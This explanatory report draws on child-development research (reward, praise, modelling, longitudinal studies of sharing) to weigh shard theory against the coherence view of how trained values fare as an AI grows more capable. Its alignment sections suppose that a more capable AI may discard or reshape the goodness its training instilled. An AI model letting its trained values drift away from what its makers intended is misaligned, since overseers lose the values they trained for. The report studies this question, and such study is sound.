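# Human moral development as evidence on whether reinforced kindness survives growing intelligence

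## The question and the two predictions it tests

Moral development is the process by which children come to care about other people and to follow rules about how to treat them. Psychologists have studied it for about a century, mostly for its own sake. More recently, some researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) have turned to it for evidence on whether a good disposition trained into a weak mind survives when that mind becomes far more capable.

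A four-year-old girl gives a playmate half of her grapes, and her father tells her how kind that was. He praises her again the next week, and he frowns when she grabs. This is reinforcement, meaning reward or correction that makes the behaviour before it more or less likely. Thirty years later she understands why he did it: he wanted a considerate daughter, and probably some quiet as well. She also sees many occasions when she would gain by not sharing, some with no risk that anyone would notice. She could take full credit for work that a colleague half did, or, as executor of an aunt's will, value the furniture slightly in her own favour. If she still shares, something has survived a very large gain in intelligence, and the argument depends on what that something is.

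Alignment researchers hope that kindness, meaning a lasting disposition to care how others fare and to act on it, survives growing intelligence. Psychologists more often measure prosocial behaviour, which is voluntary action meant to benefit someone else, such as sharing, helping or comforting. They can count such actions, but a man who gives to charity only when his colleagues are watching also scores well, even though he may have kept only a desire for approval from childhood.

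### Three ways for kindness to last

"Kindness survives growing up" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as if it settled the others.

The simplest test is whether kindness lasts over time. For example, a girl whose father praised her for being kind at four might still be kind at thirty-four, long after he stopped praising her. That result would be useful, but it would show little about the effect of growing intelligence, because accents and fears of dogs can also last for decades.

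The ability test is whether kindness lasts as a person gets better at reasoning, planning, deceiving and generally getting what she wants. Researchers can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of time by studying childhood alone, since nearly every child becomes more capable with age. Comparing people of the same age who differ in ability helps, but only partly, because two adults usually differ much less in ability than either does from a four-year-old.

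The reflection test is whether kindness survives when a person examines her own values, including where they came from and whether they conflict, and revises them. The woman passes if she understands that her father trained her and what she could gain by dropping the habit, and on consideration still wants to be kind. A brilliant person may never reflect in this way, and someone of ordinary intelligence may do it over a few hard months, so a result on the ability test doesn't settle the reflection test. Lasting kindness doesn't settle it either, since a person could stay kind for sixty years without asking why.

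None of the three tests identifies the cause of her kindness. If she is kind at thirty-four, the cause may be her father's praise, her genes, or the fact that her friends would stop seeing her if she weren't.

### What shard theory and the coherence view predict

In 2022, the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory, the view that reinforcement builds many values, each active in certain situations. These values then steer later learning and tend to preserve themselves. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit. The result is a "friendship-shard" that inclines a person towards the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

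For the girl with the grapes, the theory predicts that kindness should last, but unevenly. It should be strong in situations like those in which her father praised her and weaker in ones her childhood never touched, such as an anonymous online market. It could also erode if adult life keeps rewarding something else. Growing ability should make her kindness more effective, because a person who already cares about others uses some of that ability to help them and avoids choices she expects would make her callous. Her kindness should also mostly survive reflection, because she reflects with the values she already has, and learning that praise produced one of them is not by itself a reason to drop it. It would count against the theory if kindness faded in most people once the praise stopped, if it fell steadily as ability rose, or if people commonly gave it up on learning where it came from.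 Good evidence that parents' rewards and corrections have no effect on the adults their children become would also count against the theory, because even if kindness lasted, reinforcement would no longer explain it.

Both predictions are only about direction. The original theory had no exact definition of a shard and no way to measure a shard's strength, so it gives no figure for how much kindness should remain.

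The rival prediction comes mostly from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long been pessimistic about alignment. He holds the coherence view, that a more capable mind resolves its inner conflicts into consistent goals and may discard or transform what training instilled in the process. In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares describes the first minds that humans will build as tangled kludges whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He believes that such a mind will at least behave as though it had a particular goal by the time it is fully superintelligent. One reader objected that humans, the only general intelligences we can study, seem to stay unsure about their goals, so general intelligence may not make goals consistent at all. Another pointed out that a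 mind with consistent goals can still want more than one thing. An AI that wanted both heavy and light water might give 90% of its resources to one and 10% to the other. Kindness could in principle survive by receiving a similar share.

Soares applied the view to kindness in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He was writing about AI, so any forecast for people is an extrapolation. Kindness should survive the passage of time, because human adults still have messy minds and little power to rewrite them, and a makeshift value formed in childhood can last a lifetime. Growing ability is a greater risk, because a cleverer person has more ways to achieve what kindness achieves without being kind (a reputation for honesty is one of his examples). The view's distinctive prediction is that the outcome of reflection should depend heavily on how a person settles conflicts among her values. Suppose the woman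 notices that she would go to great trouble for a hurt child in front of her and almost none for a hurt child abroad. She could extend her concern or reduce it, and two people who began equally kind could go in opposite directions. It would count against the coherence view if reflective people with different upbringings and styles of argument mostly converged on the same or wider kindness.

Human evidence tests shard theory more severely than it tests Soares's view. Shard theory is primarily a claim about people, so it would be seriously undermined if kindness regularly collapsed in clever or reflective adults. Soares can accept that kindness often survives in such adults, because he holds that human niceness depends on quirks of human brains and of the ancestral environment, and because the minds that worry him would be far better than any person at revising themselves. His explanation might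 be true, though a sceptic could call it convenient.

### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes down to which piece of human history one treats as the training run.

In the evolution comparison, natural selection is the trainer and the human species is the trained system. Selection favours inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. It did so throughout human prehistory, yet people use contraception. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact and very simple target did not produce creatures who pursue that target. He adds that the break came late, with a burst of technology and self-examination that was extremely fast by the standards of natural selection, and that farming didn't cause it. He concludes that "capabilities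 generalize further than alignment", meaning that skill carries over into new circumstances better than attachment to the training target does.

Soares gave a more everyday version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led human ancestors to eat well, and then people invented Oreos. Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* illustrates the opposite result by imagining creatures who care only about genetic fitness. They take no interest in sex with birth control, and they eat because they have reasoned that food helps them reproduce. Humans are plainly not like that, since they regularly trade fitness off against other things. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates this modest observation from a stronger claim, which someone could reject while accepting the observation. He believes that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human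 values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

In the lifetime-learning comparison, the trainer is instead upbringing together with the brain's own reward signals, and the trained system is one person. Shard theorists prefer this comparison. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced shard theory as a perspective centred on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Seen this way, the woman who still shares at thirty-four is an encouraging result, because her father taught her to share when her mind was weak and she kept sharing after it became strong.

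So if she shares her money and has decided against having children, she counts as a success in one comparison and a failure in the other. Part of this conflict is only apparent, because the two comparisons are used to ask different questions. People who use evolution ask whether the trained creature ever came to want the trainer's target, fitness, while people who use upbringing usually ask whether the child keeps a value she did come to hold. Both answers could be right, since training might often miss its target and still produce lasting values. Kindness may be an example. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, humans are kind because kinder ancestors had more children, which makes kindness a by-product of selection for fitness, and it persists in plenty of people who want no children. Upbringing can also miss its target. A father who rewards sharing may raise a daughter who cares mainly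 about being seen to share, and that attachment might last as long as kindness would have.

### Correlations, averages and twins

Most of the evidence on people comes as a handful of statistics, and it is easy to read more into them than they contain.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Researchers use it as a common unit for comparing groups. If one group averages half a standard deviation above another in helpfulness, the typical member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower group. Psychologists would consider that a respectable difference, although the two groups still overlap a lot.

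A correlation, written $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Researchers compute it by converting each score into standard deviations above or below its mean, multiplying each person's two converted scores, and averaging the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose they score the same people for kindness at four and at thirty-four, and the scores follow bell curves. If $r$ is 0.3, a child from the kinder half has about a 60% chance of being in the kinder half as an adult, compared with 50% by chance. That probability rises to 67% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.7.

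Unreliable measurement lowers these correlations. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$, where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures (a measure's reliability is, in effect, its correlation with a repeat of itself). If the true correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.3. Watching a child share grapes for one afternoon is not a very reliable way to measure her character, so a low correlation across thirty years may reflect poor measurement as much as real change in her character.

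A correlation between scores for the same trait at two ages measures rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to others. It doesn't measure mean-level change, which is the rise or fall of the whole group's average with age. Imagine four children who score 2, 4, 6 and 8 for kindness. If they later score 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the group's average score has halved. If they instead score 8, 6, 4 and 2, the average is unchanged, but their order has reversed and the correlation is −1.

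The first of those outcomes would be more alarming for the question of whether kindness survives, and a study that reported only rank-order stability would miss it. Mean-level change is also harder to measure between childhood and adulthood, because no single test suits both ages. For example, nobody knows how to put a child's sharing of grapes and an adult's honest valuation of an aunt's furniture on the same scale.

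Twin studies address part of the question of causes. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins resemble each other in kindness more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance presumably comes from genes. In the simplest version, researchers divide the differences between people into a genetic part $h^2$ (the heritability), a part $c^2$ from surroundings that make twins alike, and a remainder $e^2$. Then the correlation between identical twins is

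$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2$$

and between fraternal twins it is

$$r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first and doubling gives $h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$. With invented correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, heritability is 0.40, shared surroundings account for 0.10 and the remainder is 0.50. The method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the trait, that parents don't resemble each other genetically on it, and that genetic effects add together.

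Upbringing can affect children in ways that the 0.10 leaves out, so the figure should not be read as the contribution of upbringing. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, so it depends on who is in the population. If every parent in a sample praised sharing equally, praise would create no differences between the children and would add nothing to $c^2$, even if no child would have shared without it. If a father praises one twin more than the other, the effect goes into the remainder, along with measurement error. And if a child's cheerful temperament, which is partly genetic, leads adults to praise her more, the calculation counts the effect of that praise as genetic.

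## How reward and correction turn into kindness

The simplest account of what praise does to a child is a learning rule that psychologists have used in one form or another since the 1950s. Let $V$ stand for the reward a girl expects from sharing, and $r$ for the reward she actually gets, with 1 for praise and 0 for no response at all. After each occasion her expectation moves part of the way towards what happened:

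$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that she closes each time. Suppose it is 0.2 and she starts with no expectation. Her father's first praise raises $V$ to 0.2 and the second raises it to 0.36. After $n$ praised occasions, $V = 1 - 0.8^n$, which is about 0.89 after ten. If he then stops, $V$ loses a fifth of its value on each further occasion without praise, and after ten it is down to about 0.10.

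If kindness were only an expectation of reward, it should fade in this way and be gone long before she is thirty-four. A lower learning rate wouldn't prevent this. With $\alpha = 0.01$, 500 praised occasions raise $V$ to 0.99, but another 500 without praise bring it back below 0.01, because $V$ rises and falls at the same rate.

Animals rewarded only some of the time usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The rule predicts the opposite. If a father praises his daughter half the times she shares, her $V$ ends up near 0.5, so once he stops, it falls close to zero sooner than if he had praised her every time. Most parents praise only some of the time, so the rule probably exaggerates how fast the effect of praise disappears.

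Praise may not be her only reward, either. People may well be born finding smiles rewarding, and if a playmate's smile is worth 0.5 to her and the smiles continue, $V$ falls only towards 0.5. But smiles can't explain why she would appraise her aunt's furniture honestly when nobody will ever check, because that takes something other than the expectation of reward.

### Habits, and how to tell them from goals

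One possibility is that rewarded kindness becomes a habit, a response that a situation triggers even when the person no longer cares about the original reward. Goal-directed action, by contrast, depends on still wanting the result. The two can look identical from outside, so psychologists distinguish them with a devaluation test, which makes the reward less desirable and checks whether the behavior continues.

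In the standard version, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever and follows them with an injection that causes nausea, so that the rat no longer wants them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, because if it still delivered pellets, the rat could learn afresh that pressing leads to something nasty. If the rat now presses less, it had been pressing to get the pellets, but if it presses as much as before, it has a habit. Christopher Adams found in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back, while rats trained with 500 largely did not.

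The evidence that long practice also turns people's actions into habits is weaker. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over several days kept pressing for a snack after they had eaten their fill of it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported that they had tried to induce habits through extra training in five experiments and failed in all five.

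For the girl with the grapes, a quarrel might be the equivalent of the nausea. Suppose that at twenty she falls out with her father and stops caring what he thinks. If she also stops sharing, she was sharing for his approval. If she carries on, she might have a habit, or she might care about the people she shares with. A better test between these two is a playmate who is allergic to grapes. Someone with a mere habit of sharing would be inclined to hand over the grapes anyway, whereas someone who cared about the playmate would look for something else to share. Kindness in this report's sense is therefore goal-directed, with the other person's welfare as the goal. It should continue after the praise stops, but change at once when the help no longer benefits the other person.

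This matters for the ability test because a habit could easily last through a large gain in intelligence without ever drawing on it. Kindness that does draw on the new ability has to work more like a goal.

### How a reward might build a value

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reward could produce something like that. When the girl's father praises her for handing over grapes, her brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to the reward, a step called credit assignment. According to CHAI's summary, the brain also generalises those thoughts, so they become more likely in similar situations too.

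The effect of the praise depends on what the girl was thinking when she shared the grapes. If she was thinking that her playmate looked left out, the praise strengthens her attention to left-out playmates, but if she was thinking that her father was watching, it strengthens her attention to him. Her father sees the same act and gives the same praise in both cases, but he is training different values and has no direct way to find out which.

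The resulting value, tied to situations like the first one, then affects what she learns next. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, illustrates this with an infant who has learned to reach for a bright red disc because it turned out to be a lollipop. Reaching gets the infant more lollipops, and each one gives the reaching more "staying power". If crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to grab, credit assignment strengthens the crying too, and the value is now active in more situations. Similarly, a girl who has come to enjoy her playmates' pleasure would seek out playmates, find more chances to please them, and so strengthen that value.

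On this theory, the daughter's kindness doesn't fade as the simple rule predicts when her father stops rewarding it, because she now arranges occasions that reward her. Rewards in adulthood can still undo his work because, as Pope said on AXRP, the brain's reward circuitry shapes thought throughout life. He also said that feedback from other people affects which of our own tendencies we endorse. Most people want to stay good, for example, but a programmer may not care whether she stays better at Python than at JavaScript.

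It is less clear how well shard theory fits real brains. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with psychological and neuroscientific work on learning. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that might make values less tied to particular situations. A child who hears "we share in this family" could apply the idea in many situations where nobody has rewarded her for sharing. If that is common, kindness should vary less between situations than shard theory suggests.

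The idea that a means can become an end is much older. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, so the bond between them is "historical, not functional". In his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, although nobody now pays or praises him for a careful one. A mother who at first looks after an unwanted baby for fear of the neighbours comes to love him, and stands by him when he becomes a criminal.

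He supported this with experiments as well as anecdotes. Rats trained on a task only when hungry would often still perform it when full, a rough early version of the devaluation test. In another experiment, researchers put an irritant on rats' ears twice. A month later, the rats were still scratching far more than normal, although no irritation was visible under a microscope.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected that if practised means become ends, people should have a passion for getting dressed, and nobody does. Allport granted that a perfected skill usually doesn't motivate people by itself. He thought the lasting motives are those that can never be finished, such as learning, craft and love. Caring for other people would seem to qualify, since there is always someone else who needs help. On this view, an automatic habit of sharing is different from a motive to be kind, and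 only the motive would push a person to find new ways of helping.

Allport's theory has much in common with shard theory. In both, an established interest selects what a person notices, and Allport cited evidence that people with artistic interests remember more items about art from a newspaper. But he described the result and said little about how it happens. Rewards that never stopped could also explain his examples, since the banker may have liked the sea all along. And functional autonomy preserves bad motives as readily as good ones. One of Allport's examples is a miser who keeps hoarding long after he needs to.

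### What prizes and praise do to helping

Experiments on children fit neither the simple rule nor the idea that adults build kindness from nothing. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had 24 infants aged 18 months watch a man they had just met run into difficulties. In one task he dropped a marker and strained to reach it, and in another he bumped into a closed cabinet with his hands full of magazines. Each of the ten tasks had a control version in which the man had no problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each infant saw five tasks in the problem version and five in the control version.

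The infants received no reward or praise. In six of the ten tasks, they did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help. In 84% of cases they helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything about his problem.

Two years later, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, the same researchers, Warneken and Tomasello, tested how rewards affect this helpfulness. They divided 36 toddlers into three groups of twelve. In one group, the adult gave a child a cube that worked a jingling machine each time she handed back a dropped object. In another, the adult thanked and praised her, and in the third, the adult took the object without a word. After a child had helped five times, the cubes and praise stopped. She then had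 nine more chances to help, but now she usually had to leave a musical toy to do it.

| What the adult did in the first phase | Helping in the second phase, with no reward or praise |
|---|---|
| Gave a cube | 53% of trials |
| Praised the child | 81% |
| Did not respond | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped significantly less than either of the other groups. The difference between the children who were praised and those who got no response was small enough to be due to chance.

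The children who got no response helped most, though a child who learned only from reward should not have helped at all in that group. Helping in the cube group fell well below where it would have been without cubes, whereas ordinary fading after a reward stops should only have returned it to that level. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children came to see helping as merely a means of getting cubes. Such a change would reverse Allport's process, in which a means becomes an end.

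The experiment had only twelve children per group, and it can't show that the effect lasts because the second phase followed straight after the first. It also included only children who were already keen to help, and the researchers note that rewards might do some good where a child's inclination is weak. Later work gives the original finding some support. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016), rewards made three-year-olds less willing to give up something of their own, which is closer to the grapes than picking up a pen is. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the toddler procedure with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped cooperating. But stopping altogether is a blunt measure, since only two children did so even in the original experiment.

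Praise did no clear harm to the toddlers, but it added nothing measurable either. Henderlong and Lepper's *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* reviewed three decades of evidence and concluded that praise can strengthen, weaken or leave unchanged a child's wish to do something for its own sake. Praise works best when it seems sincere and doesn't feel controlling. The review cites a study by Joan Grusec in which four-year-olds who received more praise from their mothers for kind acts performed fewer of them. The mothers may have praised more because their children were reluctant to share, so this is poor evidence that praise backfires. Still, we can't assume that praise reinforces whatever it follows. A reinforcer is defined by its effect on behaviour, so we have to test whether a parent's praise is one.

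The wording of praise may matter as well. In 1980 Grusec and Erica Redler published an experiment on children who had won marbles and given some to poor children. According to the psychologist Adam Grant, the experimenter told some of the seven- and eight-year-olds that giving the marbles was "a nice and helpful thing to do", and told others that they were the kind of people who like to help whenever they can. When the children had further chances to be generous a couple of weeks later, those praised for their character gave more. In one test about 45% of them gave craft materials to children in hospital, against about 10% of those praised only for the act. The advantage seems to depend on age, since Grusec and Redler did not find it in five-year-olds or ten-year-olds. Mills and Grusec again found benefits from praising character in eight- and nine-year-olds (*Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral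 Consequences of Praising Altruism*, 1989).

The simple rule does not predict this result, because both groups received about the same amount of approval and $r$ should have been about equal. The groups differed in what a child could conclude about herself. (Henderlong and Lepper would count "you seem like the kind of person who likes to help" as labelling rather than praise.) A child who accepts the label has a reason to share when nobody is there to approve. That reason may not be very kind, since she could be protecting her picture of herself, with little thought for the children in hospital.

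### Example, explanation and willing obedience

Children learn much of what they know about kindness without being rewarded for being kind. *The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (Maccoby, 1992) lists work on modelling, altruism, language and attachment among the findings that seriously weakened simple reinforcement theory, the older behaviourist view of upbringing.

In J. Philippe Rushton's 1975 experiment, the best known on modelling, 140 children aged seven to eleven watched an adult win tokens at a game and either donate some to a poor child or keep them. The adult then recommended generosity, recommended selfishness or did neither, and the children played for tokens of their own. Children who had seen the adult donate gave about 85% more than the norm, whether or not the adult also recommended generosity, and 49% more even when the adult recommended selfishness. Children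 who had seen the adult keep the tokens gave little, regardless of what the adult recommended.

Rushton tested the children again two months later. The most generous were now those who had seen the adult give without preaching, and they gave 31% more than children who had seen the same gift but also heard preaching. The effect of one short example had lasted two months with no reward to sustain it. However, the second test used the same game, so it can't show that the children had become more generous in other situations.

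Preaching sometimes works. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, schoolchildren heard an adult's appeal and could then anonymously give away part of their earnings. Appeals to empathy increased their giving whoever made them, even a stranger with no power over the children. Perhaps children can act more readily on a description of how someone else feels than on bare advice to be generous.

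Martin Hoffman built a theory of discipline on roughly that idea. He estimated that parents of children between two and ten try to change their child's behaviour about 50 times a day. They can threaten or punish, show that they are hurt and withdraw affection, or explain what the child has done to someone else, which Hoffman called induction. Suppose the girl snatches a toy and her father says, "Look, he's crying because you took it." A little pressure makes her listen. The words direct her attention to the boy, his distress makes her distressed too, and knowing that she caused it turns her distress into guilt. After many such episodes, she feels guilty when she merely thinks of snatching. She remembers the lesson but forgets who taught it, so the rule feels like hers. Psychologists call this internalisation, the process by which a rule first followed for reward or approval becomes one's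 own.

The theory explains why the lesson should be about the boy, which the father's frown alone would not explain. In shard theory's terms, an explanation has the child thinking the right thought when credit assignment acts on it. The supporting evidence is mostly correlational. Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found in 1967 that middle-class twelve- and thirteen-year-olds tended to show more guilt and other signs of an internalised conscience if their mothers explained more, and less if their mothers relied on power. But easygoing children are easier to reason with, and parents who explain may also pass on calm temperaments.

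Grazyna Kochanska looked more closely at the obedience itself. In a 1995 study with Nazan Aksan, she observed 103 mothers with children aged 26 to 41 months. The mothers had to get the children to tidy up toys and to leave some very attractive ones on a shelf alone. Some children showed what Kochanska calls committed compliance: they took up the task eagerly and kept at it without reminders. In situational compliance a child cooperated too, but only for as long as the mother kept prompting. Each child was later left alone with the forbidden toys. Children high in committed compliance were more likely to leave them alone, and situational compliance did not predict this. So two children could earn the same "well done" for a tidy floor while only one was making the rule her own. (Nancy Eisenberg drew a similar line between sharing that children offer and sharing they do on request.)

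An experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Tamar Kushnir supports the same conclusion and is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided which children had a choice. As Dewar (2020) describes it, 72 children aged three to five each received a sticker and met a sad puppet. Some had to give the puppet the sticker, and others could choose. When they later had three stickers and met another sad character, children in every group gave at least one, but those who gave two or three were mainly the ones who had chosen the first time. Correction that leaves no choice may produce a kind act but teach the child little about why she did it.

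### How much is taught at all

All this assumes that children need to learn kindness from adults, but they may have less to learn than Allport thought. He believed that a child begins life completely selfish and would stay "wolfish and piggish" if her motives never changed. The toddlers who fetched markers for a stranger make that hard to believe. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarises further experiments in which toddlers helped whether or not anyone was watching or thanked them, and even when the person in difficulty was facing away and didn't know they needed help.

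For a while there seemed to be evidence from much younger infants. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. When the babies could then reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this to mean that humans have a moral sense before they can speak, and before praise could have given them one.

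A far larger replication, led by Kelsey Lucca for the ManyBabies consortium, did not find the preference. It pooled data from 37 laboratories and 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. About 49% chose the helper, roughly what chance would produce. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which wasn't distinguishable from chance either. The laboratories used filmed shows instead of live puppets, which may have affected the result. Still, with 567 infants against 28, the larger study should count for much more, and the hill experiment is no longer a sound basis for an argument about innate kindness.

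Preferring a helpful puppet is not the same as helping, so the evidence that toddlers help doesn't depend on what they preferred at six months. It is harder to know what those toddlers experienced before they were tested. Warneken and Tomasello argued that infants of 18 months are too young to have had much verbal encouragement. But an experiment by Audun Dahl and colleagues, as described in Parenting Science's *The effects of praise on kids*, found that encouragement doubled helping among children younger than 15 months. Adults can evidently influence helping very early, and parents may be doing so long before researchers test the child.

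*Beyond Good and Evil*, a review of helping and sharing in the first five years of life, sets out competing explanations for this behaviour. Some researchers think children must learn prosocial behaviour through reinforcement. Others think children begin with an indiscriminate urge to help and become more selective with age. Still others think even the earliest helping is partly strategic, aimed at gaining company or a good reputation. Researchers haven't settled this, but Hepach and Daniel (2026), in *How developing prosocial motivations shape children's altruism*, treat the order in which intrinsic, extrinsic and strategic motives appear as important for any attempt to encourage altruism.

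*The roots of human altruism* (2008) probably fits the experiments best. It holds that an early tendency to help comes first, and that upbringing and other people's reactions then shape it. Reinforcement alone would not easily explain the 89% result in the group that got no response. Rushton's two-month effect would be hard to explain if the tendency were only inborn, as would the children who gave more after hearing that they were helpful people.

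So the girl with the grapes is a weaker example of a trained disposition than she first appears, because her father may have begun with a daughter who already wanted to help. But picking up a stranger's marker takes a toddler a few seconds, while giving away half her grapes is a real loss, and being fair to people she will never meet is harder still. Her father's teaching may have mostly affected how much she would give up and for whom.

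## Whether childhood kindness lasts into adulthood

One of the longest records of kindness from preschool to adulthood covers just 32 Americans. Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues (1999), in *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions*, followed them from the age of four or five until they were 23 or 24. The researchers first watched 37 children in three preschool classes for a semester, and only later decided to keep following them. Five children dropped out in the early rounds, mostly because they had moved away. The other 32 all stayed in the study until the eleventh and last round, when one woman declined to take part.

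Observers watched each child for at least 70 two-minute periods, spread over six to eleven weeks. They noted each time she shared something she had, or helped or comforted someone, and whether another child had asked her to. Comforting was so rare that they counted it as helping. That left four kinds of act: spontaneous sharing, compliant sharing (sharing on request), spontaneous helping and compliant helping.

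Eisenberg and colleagues expected only spontaneous sharing to predict much about later kindness. A child who shares usually gives something up, while helping often requires little sacrifice, and a child who gives on request may do so for reasons other than concern for the person asking. In earlier studies, the preschoolers who complied most often tended to be unassertive children whom their peers asked repeatedly.

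Some of the later tests involved a real sacrifice. At nine or ten, and again at eleven or twelve, each child earned eight nickels, saw a poster of poor children and then sat alone with a collection can. As teenagers, the participants could help the researchers by taking home extra questionnaires and posting them back. The researchers also collected ratings of the participants' sympathy and helpfulness from the participants, their mothers and, later, their friends.

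The children who had shared more without being asked tended to give more of their nickels at both ages. At 17 or 18 they did more of the questionnaire work requested as a favour, and their mothers rated them as more helpful. They described themselves as more sympathetic in every round from their early teens to 21 or 22. In each of the last three rounds they also described themselves as more considerate or helpful, and their friends rated them as more sympathetic.

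The other three kinds of act predicted little. Compliant sharing and spontaneous helping correlated significantly with later scores no more often than expected by chance. Compliant helpers later described themselves as less easily upset by other people's troubles, but at 19 or 20 their friends rated them, if anything, as less sympathetic than average. A parent would therefore have learned little about a child's future by counting all her good deeds, and more by counting only the times she shared without being asked.

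Sympathy seems to explain part of the link between early sharing and adult prosocial behavior. Children who shared spontaneously reported more sympathy in their mid to late teens, and once the researchers took that sympathy into account, early sharing added little to their predictions of adult prosocial scores. The results did not support the reverse idea, that helpfulness in the teens leads to later sympathy. We would expect this pattern if these people had kept a concern for others and not just a habit of sharing. But the evidence is thin, since only one of six formal tests of sympathy's role gave a significant result, and four fell just short of significance.

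### How far to trust a study of 32 people

With 32 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A study this small therefore misses most weaker effects and tends to exaggerate those it detects. Even an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from 0.06 to 0.66.

Many of the correlations were only marginal, meaning that chance alone would produce one as large between 5% and 10% of the time. By a rough count, the researchers compared spontaneous sharing with about 45 later scores, and about 20 of the correlations were at least marginal, while chance would produce four or five. This difference is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores were independent, because the same people filled in similar questionnaires every couple of years. If a few generous preschoolers became, by chance, adults who describe themselves warmly,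 they would produce many positive results.

Most of those results come from participants' descriptions of themselves. Friends agreed about the sympathy, but they usually saw no difference in consideration for others or in general prosocial disposition. The participants also chose which friends the researchers could ask.

The preschool measure is limited because the children rarely shared. The average child shared spontaneously 0.023 times per two-minute period, or about twice over the whole observation. Compliant sharing happened about once per child, so it may have predicted nothing because there was too little of it to measure. But spontaneous helping was slightly more common than spontaneous sharing and didn't predict anything either, which makes it more plausible that how much a child gives up matters.

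*Prosocial development in early adulthood* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 2002) followed the same participants to ages 25 and 26. They still tended to keep their positions relative to one another, and those with higher adult scores had also tended to show more sympathy and prosocial behaviour when they were much younger. This is reassuring, but it isn't a replication because it includes no new people. A 1990 study by Richard Koestner and colleagues, cited by Eisenberg and colleagues, comes closer to the span from four to thirty-four. It reported that the way parents brought up their five-year-olds predicted how much empathy those children had at 31.

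### Larger groups over shorter periods

Newer studies include many more children but follow them for less time. They all find that differences in kindness between children last to some degree, but how strongly they appear to last depends a good deal on who measures kindness.

Paz, Davidov and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood*, visited 151 Israeli children at home at 18 months and again at three years. At each visit, an experimenter tested helping with tasks such as dropping a pen out of the experimenter's reach. To test sharing, she looked sad that she had less of a snack than the child, gave the child time to share unprompted, then hinted, and then asked. To test comforting, she and the mother pretended to be hurt or upset. Correlations between the two ages were 0.15 for practical helping, 0.24 for comforting and 0.23 for the amount of snack shared.

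Some of the correlations between different kinds of kindness were just as high. For example, toddlers who comforted others more at 18 months tended to share more at age three, with a correlation of 0.23. This suggests that the children had at least a weak general disposition to be kind, because the correlations should have been lower if they had learned only separate responses to separate situations. The result is consistent with shard theory, which allows values to spread to new situations, but gives it no particular support.

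The study also has a result similar to Eisenberg's. The table shows how many toddlers in each group shared their snack unprompted at age three.

| How the child shared at 18 months | Number of children | Shared spontaneously at three |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneously | 5 | 3 |
| After a hint | 19 | 6 |
| Only when asked outright | 19 | 0 |
| Not at all | 78 | 11 |

The toddlers who shared only when asked did worse than the ones who hadn't shared at all. Five spontaneous sharers are far too few to draw conclusions from, but the 0 out of 19 is unlikely to be chance. Compliance at 18 months may be a sign of reluctance. A toddler who shares after a hint, by contrast, may be willing but slow to see what the other person wants, which would explain why a third of that group shared spontaneously later.

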